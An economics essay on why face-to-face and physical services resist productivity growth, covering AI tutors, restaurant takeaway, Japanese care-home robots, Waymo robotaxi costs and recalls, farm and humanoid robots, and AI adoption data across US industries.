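Software can make instruction very cheap. An AI model can explain fractions at midnight, in Spanish, for the tenth time, but many pupils don't ask it to. Education researchers speak of a "five-percent problem", because only about 5% of pupils use learning software as much as its makers recommend. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes an extreme case in which pupils who were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutor averaged about two minutes in one school district and five in another.

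Better design may help with motivation. In Arizona, 6,000 pupils had access to Goblins, maths tutoring software that let them talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half solved at least two problems a week, which Barshay considers a good result for such software. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week. Pupils who used it regularly scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who did not, but the regular users may have been keener on maths to begin with.

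Adults can make sure that pupils use the software. In Tennessee, pupils practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week because the school set aside the time and a teacher was present. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) ran an experiment with supervised Khan Academy sessions in Indian schools. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, they concluded that the main constraint on such software was how schools organised its use, rather than the technology or its content. However, Oreopoulos and Low cite a study in which human tutors persuaded pupils to use reading software more without raising their achievement.

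How much supervision a child needs depends more on the child's age than on the quality of the software. A six-year-old with perfect reading software still needs an adult to settle quarrels and notice when she is ill. English law also limits infant classes to 30 pupils per teacher. Tutors in England have asked the government to consult them before it introduces AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils, partly because they fear it will lack human oversight (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*).

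Older students need much less supervision. A motivated 17-year-old can study with an AI model at home, and her parents may stop paying for a private tutor. Like a recording that replaces a concert, the model makes learning cheaper without making schools more productive.

### What the adult in the room costs

The software in the Tennessee trial cost about $15 per pupil per year. The district spent little else on the programme because it already employed the adults who ran the sessions. Intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year and raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD. The software gives a larger gain per dollar, but a school cannot match the gain from a human tutor by buying more licences for each pupil.

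The table shows the estimated full cost of a half-hour session on each of 180 school days, assuming a teacher or tutor costs $50 an hour and a classroom assistant $25.

| | Staff cost per pupil per year | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pupil with a tutor | $4,500 | $0 | $4,500 |
| Six pupils with a teacher | $750 | $0 | $750 |
| Six pupils with a teacher and an AI tutor | $750 | $15 | $765 |
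| Twelve pupils with a teacher and an AI tutor | $375 | $15 | $390 |
| Thirty pupils with an assistant and an AI tutor | $75 | $15 | $90 |

For a group of six, a 3% pay rise adds $22.50 per pupil, more than the AI tutor costs. Doubling the group to 12 saves $375 per pupil, and about 23 years of annual 3% pay rises would bring the staff cost per pupil back to $750. The saving is a productivity gain only if pupils in the larger group learn as much as before.

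The Tennessee trial cannot show whether they would, because it compared different ways of using the same sessions and did not test larger groups. Better evidence on staffing comes from programmes in which pupils alternate between a human tutor and practice software, so that each tutor can teach more pupils. Oreopoulos and Low report promising signs that these programmes can keep most of the benefit of tutoring at a lower cost. The tutor still sees every pupil regularly and can notice who has stopped trying. A trial that varied both the software and the number of pupils per adult would show how many pupils each adult can teach well, provided that it measured total spending as well as test scores.

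## Restaurants and care homes

American restaurants employ about 7% of private-sector workers outside farming. For nearly 30 years their output per worker hardly changed, as Baumol would have expected. It then rose by about 15% during the pandemic and stayed there. Japanese care homes were buying robots in the same period, and the homes that bought them employed more people. Both industries depend on face-to-face service, but many restaurant customers were willing to do without it and take their food away.

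### The jump in restaurant productivity

*The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants* (Goolsbee, Syverson and colleagues, 2025) measures restaurants' productivity as sales per employee, adjusted for menu prices. Syverson agrees in Chicago Booth Review's *How Takeout and Delivery Boost Productivity* that this is roughly the number of meals a worker can put out. The figure was no higher in 2019 than in 1992. It fell by more than a fifth when the pandemic began, but soon recovered and settled 15% above its pre-pandemic level. By then, restaurants were selling about 20% more than in 2015–19 with 5% more employees, who worked slightly shorter weeks on average.

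To find out why, the researchers used phone-location and card-payment data from more than 100,000 fast-food outlets, including coffee shops, between 2019 and 2022. They assumed any phone that stayed over four hours belonged to an employee. The share of customers' visits lasting less than ten minutes rose from about half before the pandemic to over 60% by the end of 2022. Faster service would have turned many visits of 11 to 20 minutes into shorter ones, but that group did not shrink when short visits jumped. Most of the initial increase in short visits came from a drop in visits of 21 to 60 minutes, so Goolsbee and colleagues conclude that customers had switched to takeaway and delivery. Use of delivery apps rose at the same time and has stayed high.

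Outlets where visits became shorter also tended to become more productive. If the shorter visits caused the gains, the drop in visit length up to April 2022 would have raised productivity by 11.3%. The estimate is about 22% for McDonald's and Starbucks, but only 4% for Domino's and 2% for Pizza Hut, which had relied on takeaway and delivery long before the pandemic.

The researchers could rule out some other explanations. Restaurants had not become larger, since the average number of employees fell from 19.0 in 2019 to 17.9 in 2022. Higher prices were not the only cause either, because the number of customers per employee also rose. But causation could partly run the other way, because an outlet that can't find enough staff may close its dining room, which shortens visits and also leaves fewer employees for each dollar of sales.

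### How ordering by phone saves work

The study did not test ordering software separately, but a simple example illustrates how much staff time it could save. Suppose a fast-food outlet spends four minutes of staff time preparing each meal, one minute taking the order and payment at the counter, and one minute cleaning up if the customer eats in. A customer who orders by phone and takes the food home needs only the four minutes. If half the customers eat in and half order takeaway at the counter, 100 customers need 550 minutes of work. If eight of the eat-in customers instead order by phone and take the food home, the total falls by 16 minutes and output per worker rises by 3%.

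That is only about a quarter of the 11% in the study. If takeaway explains the rest, it must be mainly by bringing in extra customers. An outlet needs somebody at the grill even when it is quiet, and takeaway orders can give that person work when they would otherwise be idle. Takeaway customers also need no seats, so an outlet can serve them even when its tables are full.

According to Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay by the economist Adam Ozimek, tablets for ordering and paying at the table had already reached 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013. Restaurant productivity stayed flat for another seven years, until the pandemic changed customers' habits. Restaurants seem to have needed their customers to behave differently before they could benefit from the technology, much as factories had to change their layout to benefit from electric motors.

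Goolsbee and colleagues describe the surge as a one-time rise in the level of productivity. If wages make up a third of a restaurant's costs, 15% more output per worker makes a meal about 4% cheaper to produce. About five years of 3% annual pay rises would cancel that saving.

### What diners gave up

If a burger costs the same to eat in or take away, the statistics count the same output, even though the customer who takes it home provides the table and clears up afterwards. The blog interfluidity objects that getting customers to do more of the work may only shift the burden to them. Families did the reverse when they sent their washing to a commercial laundry. A courier's hours also don't count as restaurant labour if she works for a delivery app.

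Goolsbee and colleagues acknowledge the unpaid work but point out that fast-food outlets never provided table service, so their customers had less to lose. In a blog post about the study, *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants*, the economist Tyler Cowen considers takeaway a worse experience than eating out. Suppose he is right and a takeaway meal is worth 20% less to the customer. If eight customers in every 100 switched, the average value of a meal would fall by 1.6%, which is small compared with a productivity gain of 11%. The loss could be larger at restaurants with waiters, which the phone data did not cover. Many customers probably gained from the switch, since they kept ordering takeaway after they could eat in again.

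In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes how Starbucks automated more of its work and reduced its staff, then concluded that this had been a mistake. It has since hired more baristas and brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats so that customers will stay longer. This may lower sales per employee, but the company evidently thinks customers will pay for the added service and comfort.

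### Robots in Japanese care homes

Almost 30% of Japan's population is over 65, and care homes struggle to find staff. The work is hard on the back, and in 2017 the average hourly pay of a care worker was only 7% above the average minimum wage. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, about a quarter of which had a robot. The most common type was a monitor that alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. Others helped carers lift residents, including some that carers wore like a harness.

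Comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because homes with robots were larger and more likely to have a personnel manager, and some homes may buy robots because they can't find carers. The researchers therefore used differences in government subsidies. From 2015, some of Japan's 47 prefectures paid part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to about $1,000. By 2017, some prefectures planned to subsidise more than one robot per home and others none. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers* calls this variation a "geographic nudge", because it made robots cheaper for some homes for reasons unrelated to how well they were run.

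Suppose a subsidy raises the share of homes with a robot from 20% to 40%, and average staffing in the area rises by 5%. If the subsidy affects staffing only through robots, the whole increase must come from the fifth of homes that bought one because of the subsidy, so staffing in those homes rose by about 25%. The method fails if prefectures with generous subsidies also helped homes hire in other ways. Eggleston and colleagues adjusted for other subsidies and found that labour markets were similar in prefectures with and without robot subsidies.

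Robots led care homes to employ an estimated 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. All the increase was in "non-regular" staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. Managers were also 26 percentage points less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem, although the fall in staff turnover was not statistically significant. Monthly pay was almost the same in homes with and without robots, but this simple comparison does not show how robots affected pay.

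The staffing estimates are surprisingly large. In a home with 40 care workers, a 28% increase would be 11 more people. The Japanese government sets the fees, nearly all beds were already full, and robots did not raise the homes' revenue growth, so it is hard to see how a home could pay for 11 more full-time workers. Some homes may have replaced full-time workers with a larger number of part-time ones. The study provides evidence that robots did not reduce the number of people employed, but the survey did not record hours, so it can't show whether residents received more hours of care.

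A separate study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed homes over time using surveys from 2020 and 2022 and found much smaller differences in staffing. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of about eight, was associated with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people. Fewer workers quit. According to the Kellogg Institute, demand rose for part-time, less experienced workers and fell for experienced ones.

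Residents seem to have benefited too. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports that homes with robots had 26% fewer pressure ulcers, which are caused by lying too long in one position, and 7% fewer falls at night. Staff also restrained residents less often, but robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls. These are correlations, and a home that was already improving its care might also have bought robots. If the robots caused these differences, they mostly improved the quality of care. ITIF puts the productivity gain at only 2%, far less than restaurants achieved by changing the service.

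### Why the robots did not replace carers

Each robot did only a small part of a carer's job. A monitor can alert staff that a resident has fallen, but somebody still has to help her up. Monitors do save some work. In a government survey, 32% of workers who had used them said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. But a care home still needs night staff even if each carer saves a few minutes per shift.

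Staffing rules were not the main obstacle. Japan requires at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, but the average long-stay home had one for every 1.2. At that ratio, a home with 60 residents had about 50 care workers and nurses, when the rule required 20. Managers could have cut staff but apparently thought they needed the workers they had. Many had vacancies they could not fill, so a robot that made the job less painful could help them keep staff. In a 2020 survey, 86% of managers agreed that wearable lifting aids reduced the physical burden on workers.

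Robots also create work. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which staff had to deal with technical faults and help residents use the robots. Nursing staff were more willing to accept robots for lifting and indirect tasks than for bathing, feeding or keeping residents company.

The paper appeared in August 2026, but its data are from 2017, and the later surveys ended in 2022. Eggleston and colleagues expect newer systems to coordinate more of the work in a care home, though they still see these systems as helping carers. Neither study can show what would happen if robots could take over far more of the job by safely washing and dressing residents.

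### Presence as a means and presence as the product

Baumol's distinction between labour as a means and labour as the product also applies to the separate tasks within a face-to-face service. Most diners would not mind if a machine brought their plates to the table instead of a waiter. But a lonely care-home resident who wants company does not get it from a machine that brings her dinner on time. A useful test is whether customers would be equally happy with the same result from a machine at the same price. If so, the worker's presence is a means, and a good enough machine can replace the worker in that task.

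Most jobs include both kinds of presence. In *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), an Economic Innovation Group podcast interview, Ozimek suggests dividing a job into tasks. A tablet can handle payment while the waiter welcomes and advises guests. A machine can help a care-home resident out of her chair while a carer asks whether she is in pain. Lee and colleagues found that carers in homes with robots shifted their effort towards such "human touch" tasks.

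However, the two parts of the job are often hard to separate. A carer talks to a resident while dressing her, so a machine that took over the dressing could also take away the conversation. The resident would benefit only if the home gave the carer time to sit with her instead of assigning the carer more residents.

A man who wants a short haircut may care only about the result, and some men already use clippers at home. Other customers go to a salon partly for advice and conversation. Hairdressers' output per hour looks equally stagnant in both cases because no machine can yet give a good haircut. If one could, it would probably attract the first kind of customer but not the second. We therefore cannot tell from stagnant productivity whether customers want a person or merely have no alternative.

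**Music** offers a longer test. The player piano, invented in 1895, could play without a pianist, but hotels and bars still hire pianists and rarely use the machine. Recordings did replace the musicians who accompanied silent films, because the audience had come for the film. Ozimek notes that the United States now has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. One of his readers replied that there are only about half as many musicians per person as in 1900, because the population has grown much faster. Live performance has survived, but most people hear most of their music without a musician present.

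Childcare is harder to classify because the parent pays and the child receives the care. A parent who needs to work wants the carer there partly to keep the child safe, while for the child the carer's attention is the service itself. If cameras let one carer look after ten toddlers instead of five, each carer would free twice as many parents to work, but each child would get half as much attention. Imas includes childcare and nursing among the jobs in which a worker's warmth and attention are part of what people value.

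### Will people keep paying for human service?

Ozimek argues that many jobs that machines could do have survived because customers want a person to do them. He also believes that human service is a "normal good", which people buy more of as they become richer. Expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets and may have separate staff to advise on wine or clear the table between courses. Wealth from AI could therefore increase demand for waiters, carers and musicians.

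His evidence is weaker for waiters than for pianists. He says that tablets have, in theory, fully automated the waiter's job, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. But a tablet only takes the order and the payment, and restaurants may still employ waiters because someone has to carry the plates. A robot that carried them cheaply would be a better test of whether diners want human waiters.

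As evidence on income, Imas notes that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio was larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites research that attributes over three quarters of past shifts in spending between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. But rich and poor households face much the same prices today, so comparing them cannot show what either would do if human service became several times as expensive as the automated version.

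In the table's example, a restaurant meal costs $24 with a tablet and $30 with a waiter. Pay grows about 3% a year, so it doubles over 24 years, while the price of the meal without a waiter stays the same.

| | Today | After 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Meal with a tablet | $24 | $24 |
| Meal with a waiter | $30 | $36 |
| Extra cost of the waiter | 25% | 50% |
| Work needed to pay for the waiter, if the diner's pay rises from $20 to $40 an hour | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
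| Work needed if the diner still earns $20 an hour | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |

As with Baumol's concerts, a diner whose pay has kept up can afford table service as easily as before, but she may now prefer to spend the extra $12 on something else.

Ozimek accepts that people may give up human service if the machine is much cheaper or better. People still like handmade furniture, but most buy factory-made. Preferences can also change once people get used to an alternative, as the lasting switch to takeaway suggests. Daniel Susskind writes in *What will remain for people to do* that machines have repeatedly taken over tasks experts thought they could not do. He is discussing what machines can do rather than what people want, but a more capable machine gives customers more reason to reconsider their preference for human service.

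Care-home residents may have less choice than diners. Most no longer earn a wage, so their incomes may not keep up with carers' pay, and in Japan public insurance covers much of the cost. Even if residents value human company highly, how much they get will depend largely on what governments and insurers will pay for.

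## Driverless taxis, farm machines and robots

Dispatching software helps truck drivers find loads, but software that drives the truck would replace them, which cheaper fuel cannot do. Software could therefore transform physical sectors by operating machines, a possibility the comparison with oil leaves out. But each additional machine costs far more to build than a program costs to copy.

### How farming became a fast-improving sector

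Farming shows how much productivity can grow in a physical sector. Jones and Tonetti estimate that total factor productivity in farming grew 3.3% a year from 1950 to 2021, compared with 1.2% in American private business from 1950 to 2023. Over those periods, productivity rose about tenfold in farming and less than two and a half times in private business.

The US Department of Agriculture's estimate of farm TFP growth looks much lower, at 1.49% a year between 1948 and 2021 (USDA Economic Research Service, 2024). The department counts seed, feed, fertiliser and other purchases as inputs, whereas Jones and Tonetti measure only the value that farms add to them. Suppose a farm buys $55 of supplies and sells its crops for $100. If it produces 1.5% more from the same inputs, the extra $1.50 is 1.5% of its sales but 3.3% of the $45 of value it adds. The private business figure also uses value added,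 so 3.3% is the right number to compare with it.

Tractors and combine harvesters replaced horses and field hands, but machines account for only part of the growth in farm productivity. The USDA's Economic Research Service also credits better crop and animal genetics, better management and changes in the structure of farming. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 28% of farm TFP growth would not have happened if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. For private business, the figure is at least 87%. Both estimates are rough because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each decade.

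Even tractors spread slowly, and did not outnumber horses and mules on American farms until 1954, about half a century after the first petrol models went on sale. In a 2014 paper, the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri attribute much of the delay to low farm wages, which gave farmers little reason to save labour, and to the poor quality of early tractors.

### What satellite guidance saves

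A guidance system uses satellite signals to steer a tractor in evenly spaced lines, so that its passes overlap less. The driver stays in the cab and takes over for turns. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, American farmers used guidance on 58% of their corn acreage in 2016 and 65% of their cotton acreage in 2019.

In a survey for *Energy savings by adopting precision agriculture in rural USA* (Bora, Nowatzki and Roberts, 2012), North Dakota farmers estimated that automatic steering had cut their machine time by 5.75% and their fuel use by 5.33%. Only 60 of about 1,000 farmers replied, and their farms were larger than average. A British trial, reported in Farmers Weekly's *Farm trial proves precision farming pays*, measured the savings directly. Automatic steering saved 1.7 minutes and 0.84 litres of diesel per hectare when farmers pressed the soil, but no fuel when they sprayed,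 because the tractor was following tracks already in the field.

The North Dakota farmers each saved 75 hours a year, which implies that they ran their machines for about 1,300 hours. At the wage of $11.29 an hour that Bora and colleagues used, a fully driverless tractor would have saved about $15,000 a year, or roughly $7 an acre. Growing an acre of corn cost several hundred dollars at the time. The saving was small because earlier machines had already replaced so much farm labour.

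The effects on profit are also small. *Farm Profits and Adoption of Precision Agriculture* (Schimmelpfennig, 2016) estimates that guidance raised the operating profit of American corn farms by 2.5%, or 1.5% after overheads. Small farms with guidance spent much less on hired labour than small farms without it, but large farms with guidance spent more, possibly because they hired specialists to run the new systems.

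Fiechter (2026), in *Extracting Value from Precision Agriculture Technology is Difficult*, followed 570 Kansas farms for 21 years and compared their revenue with their costs, which would capture both higher yields and savings. Of 17 combinations of digital farm technology, only two were associated with higher efficiency on average. One was guidance alone, and Fiechter's explanation is that farmers can use it with little learning. The other combined yield monitors with soil sampling, which farmers had had many years to learn to use.

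### Industrial robots

In *Robots at Work* (2018), the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Productivity grew faster in industries that added more robots per hour worked. They estimate that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, about 15% of the total. Robots also raised total factor productivity and lowered prices. Total employment did not clearly fall, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

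Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner later found that these results depended heavily on which industries were in the sample. Graetz and Michaels had included industries that use almost no robots, such as education, and that differ from car factories in many other ways.

Studies of individual firms also find large gains. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots produced 20 to 25% more within four years and employed more people. But a French study found that firms with robots grew partly at their competitors' expense, so employment fell across the market. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4%. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs. The evidence that robots replace labour in the tasks they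 take over is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much they add to national growth.

Most of these robots repeat the same movement in a fenced-off area where every part arrives in the same position. Few workplaces outside factories are so predictable.

### Waymo in 2026

Public roads are much less predictable than factories. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October 2026, but that Waymo's drove seven times as many nationally. Waymo's 3,000 cars gave over 400,000 rides a week in February, and by November the company was giving more than half a million. For comparison, Uber handled about 270 million trips a week worldwide, including deliveries, in the third quarter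 of 2025.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Several of the cars' failures in 2026 happened where somebody had changed the usual rules of the road. Cars drove into construction zones, passed stopped school buses and misread a police officer's directions.

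On 11 November, California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped carrying passengers on freeways nationwide. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had 11 incidents in closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but at the end of November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways. It had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June for driving into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

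The other November recall concerned manual traffic control. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating its cars two weeks before it filed the recall. Software lets a company correct thousands of cars at once, but unlike human drivers, the cars all share the same faults, and a single flaw took Waymo's whole fleet off the freeways. Updates can also fail. Regulators are investigating why most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

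### What a robotaxi saves

A robotaxi saves the driver's pay but adds other costs. om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026) gives the price of Waymo's Jaguar as about $175,000, including $100,000 for sensors and computers. The article's forecast for a later model is perhaps $75,000 in total.

Waymo also pays people to advise its software in uncertain situations, but they don't drive the cars. Waymo's *Advice not control* reports that about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time in February, or one for every 43 cars. About half are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

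The table gives a rough comparison, assuming that:

- A human driver costs $20 an hour and covers 15 miles an hour, including waiting time.
- An ordinary taxi costs $35,000, and every vehicle lasts 300,000 miles.
- Remote agents cost $25 an hour.
- Each robotaxi needs two hours of cleaning and charging a day at $25 an hour, plus $20 a day for depot space.
- It drives 190 miles a day, the average for Waymo's cars in February.

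| Cost per mile | Taxi with a driver | Robotaxi costing $175,000 | Robotaxi costing $75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | $1.33 | $0 | $0 |
| Vehicle and sensors | $0.12 | $0.58 | $0.25 |
| Remote agents | $0 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Cleaning, charging and depot | done by the driver | $0.37 | $0.37 |
| Total | $1.45 | $1.02 | $0.69 |

The robotaxi needs about two and a half hours of human work a day, while a driver would take nearly 13 hours to cover the same distance. Output per hour of work is about five times as high, not counting the engineers' time. Costs fall by much less, 30% with the expensive car and about half with the cheaper one. The saving also depends on how long the vehicle lasts. If the $175,000 car wore out after 150,000 miles, it would cost $1.61 a mile to run, more than the taxi with a driver.

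The table leaves out energy, insurance, mapping and software development, and Waymo's cost per mile is not public. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several other ventures. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the group took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those figures don't show whether an extra ride makes or loses money, because they combine the cost of running taxis with the cost of research and expansion. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates Waymo's cost at about $1.40 a mile, but outsiders can only guess at important parts of it, such as how long the sensors last and how many people work in the depots.

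Lower costs may not lead to lower fares soon. When the price-comparison app Obi checked fares in San Francisco in spring 2025, the average Waymo ride cost $20.43 and the average Uber ride $15.58. Some passengers evidently paid extra to travel without a driver, although in other services, such as restaurants, some customers pay extra to be served by a person.

### Humanoid robots at work

So far, each machine does one kind of job. Makers of humanoid robots hope to sell a machine that can do many jobs in buildings designed for people.

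According to BMW, a humanoid robot made by the company Figure worked for ten months in 2025 at the carmaker's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It did one repetitive task, putting sheet-metal parts in place for welding, and moved over 90,000 of them in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. A full-time employee works that many hours in about 31 weeks.

Agility Robotics reported in November 2025 that its humanoid Digit robots had moved 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. That took about 17 months, an average of fewer than 300 crates per working day. A person moving two a minute would finish that many in under two and a half hours. The robots did useful work, but the result doesn't show that a humanoid can take over a whole job.

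Specialised robots are far more common. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, and many of them carry shelves to workers who pick out the items.

### Why machines spread more slowly than software

A new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days because they already own the phones and computers it runs on, but every robot has to be manufactured. The research firm Omdia estimates that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If they doubled their output every year, their total would pass 10 million in 2034. That is about 6% of the number of workers in the United States, although a robot that works day and night could do more than one person's job.

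Machines also become cheaper more slowly than software. Graetz and Michaels report that the price of industrial robots fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by about 80% after allowing for better quality. Ghauri reports that the price of AI reasoning fell 300-fold in one year. Even free software would not reduce the price of a robotaxi's tyres, battery or sensors.

A machine is also worth buying only if it is kept busy. Suppose a humanoid robot costs $90,000, lasts three years and works half as fast as a person. If it runs for 5,000 hours a year, the work a person does in an hour costs $12, excluding repairs and electricity. If it runs for only 1,250 hours a year, the same work costs $48.

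Reliability determines whether a robot replaces a worker or just shifts the worker to fixing its mistakes. Suppose a robot handles 72 parts an hour, as BMW's did, and each mistake takes an attendant five minutes to fix. If it fails on 10% of parts, it needs 36 minutes of attention an hour, so one attendant cannot look after two robots. If it fails on 1%, one attendant can look after about 16. A small improvement in the software can therefore save a lot of labour.

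Software improvements spread quickly once the machines are in place. In 2025 Amazon introduced an AI model to direct its warehouse robots and expected it to cut their travel time by 10%. If the robots spend most of their time travelling, this saving is like adding about 100,000 robots without building them.

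## Artificial intelligence in American industries since 2023

AI models can spread much faster than robots, and American productivity has been growing quickly. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to CNFOL's *About 83% of US productivity growth comes from 12 industries highly exposed to AI* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial website. But a few industries have produced most of the recent growth, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

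### Any use and heavy use

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms whether they have recently used AI in any part of the business. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The share had reached 25% by 1 November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, although the Bureau had reworded the question in October. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of firms with 20 to 49.

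AI use also differs by industry. In spring 2026 it was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, and 33.9% in finance and insurance (Your AI Reference, 2026). Health care and social assistance was near the national average at about 21%, but nursing homes and other residential care used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and clinics. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same national survey, reports that construction, transport and farming lagged behind.

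*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the firms that use AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist workers, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which 41% of workers had used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week.

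*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around the end of 2025, 69% of the firms used AI, yet 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity in the past three years. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Doubling someone's productivity for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week would raise her weekly output by less than 4%. A 25% gain in those hours would add less than 1%, which a manager could easily miss. Trials with doctors and teachers found similarly small time savings. Executives in hotels, restaurants and shops nonetheless expected AI to cut more jobs at their firms over the next three years than the average executive did.

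The executives' 69% is higher than the Census Bureau's 18% for the same winter partly because the Bureau counts every firm equally, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. This cannot fully explain the gap, because when the Bureau's economists gave more weight to larger firms, the share rose only to 32%, while the American part of the executive survey gives 78% with similar weighting. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau may report only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI. By another measure, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

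### Twelve industries out of 64

Productivity has grown fastest in the information sector, which uses AI most. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (St. Louis Fed, FRED Blog, 2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector employs only 1.8% of American workers, and its productivity was growing quickly long before generative AI, with an average increase of 7.7% a year since 2010.

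Part of the sector's recent productivity gain comes from employing fewer people. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) calculates that the sector's output rose by 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while its employment fell by 10%. Output per job therefore rose by 50%, but it would have risen by 35% if the sector had produced the same output with no job losses.

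The bank Morgan Stanley has made a similar comparison across the economy, calculating output per worker in 64 industries and grouping them by how much AI could affect their occupations. Its November 2026 report found that national output per worker grew 2.4% in the year to the second quarter. Twelve industries with high exposure to AI contributed 2.0 percentage points, and the other 52 contributed 0.4. Journalists divided 2.0 by 2.4 to get the widely quoted figure of 83%.

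Output per worker in the 12 industries grew by 7 to 8%. To contribute 2.0 points, they must therefore make up a little over a quarter of the economy, and output per worker in the other 52 industries must have grown by only about 0.5% on average. The 12 industries' share of total growth, 83%, is high partly because the others grew so little. If the others had grown by 2%, the same growth in the 12 would have accounted for only 58% of the total.

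The table gives some of the growth rates that CNFOL reports.

| Industry | Growth in output per worker, year to mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Data processing and internet publishing | +27.0% |
| Securities and investments | +17.6% |
| Publishing, including software | about +9% |
| Computer systems design | about +9% |
| Hospitals | +0.3% |
| Construction | 0% |
| Legal services | −1.8% |
| Trucking | −11.4% |
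| General merchandise stores | −11.8% |

Many of the fastest-growing industries build, sell or trade the products of the AI boom, so their figures may reflect strong demand as well as better ways of working. Exposure to AI does not guarantee higher productivity. Law firms do a lot of work that AI models can help with, but they hired more people while their output stayed flat.

One year's figures for a single industry are also unreliable. The fall of a tenth in trucking productivity over twelve months more likely reflects fewer loads or errors in the data than a loss of know-how. Some of the large increases call for the same caution. In computer manufacturing, growth in output per worker went from 13.0% at the end of 2025 to −1.1% two quarters later.

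Still, the share from AI-exposed industries has been rising for some time. *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) describes an earlier edition of Morgan Stanley's analysis, in which the most exposed quarter of industries contributed 0.7 percentage points to growth in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. The bank may have defined the group slightly differently in that edition. Productivity growth was also concentrated between 1998 and 2003, when seven sectors produced 85% of it.

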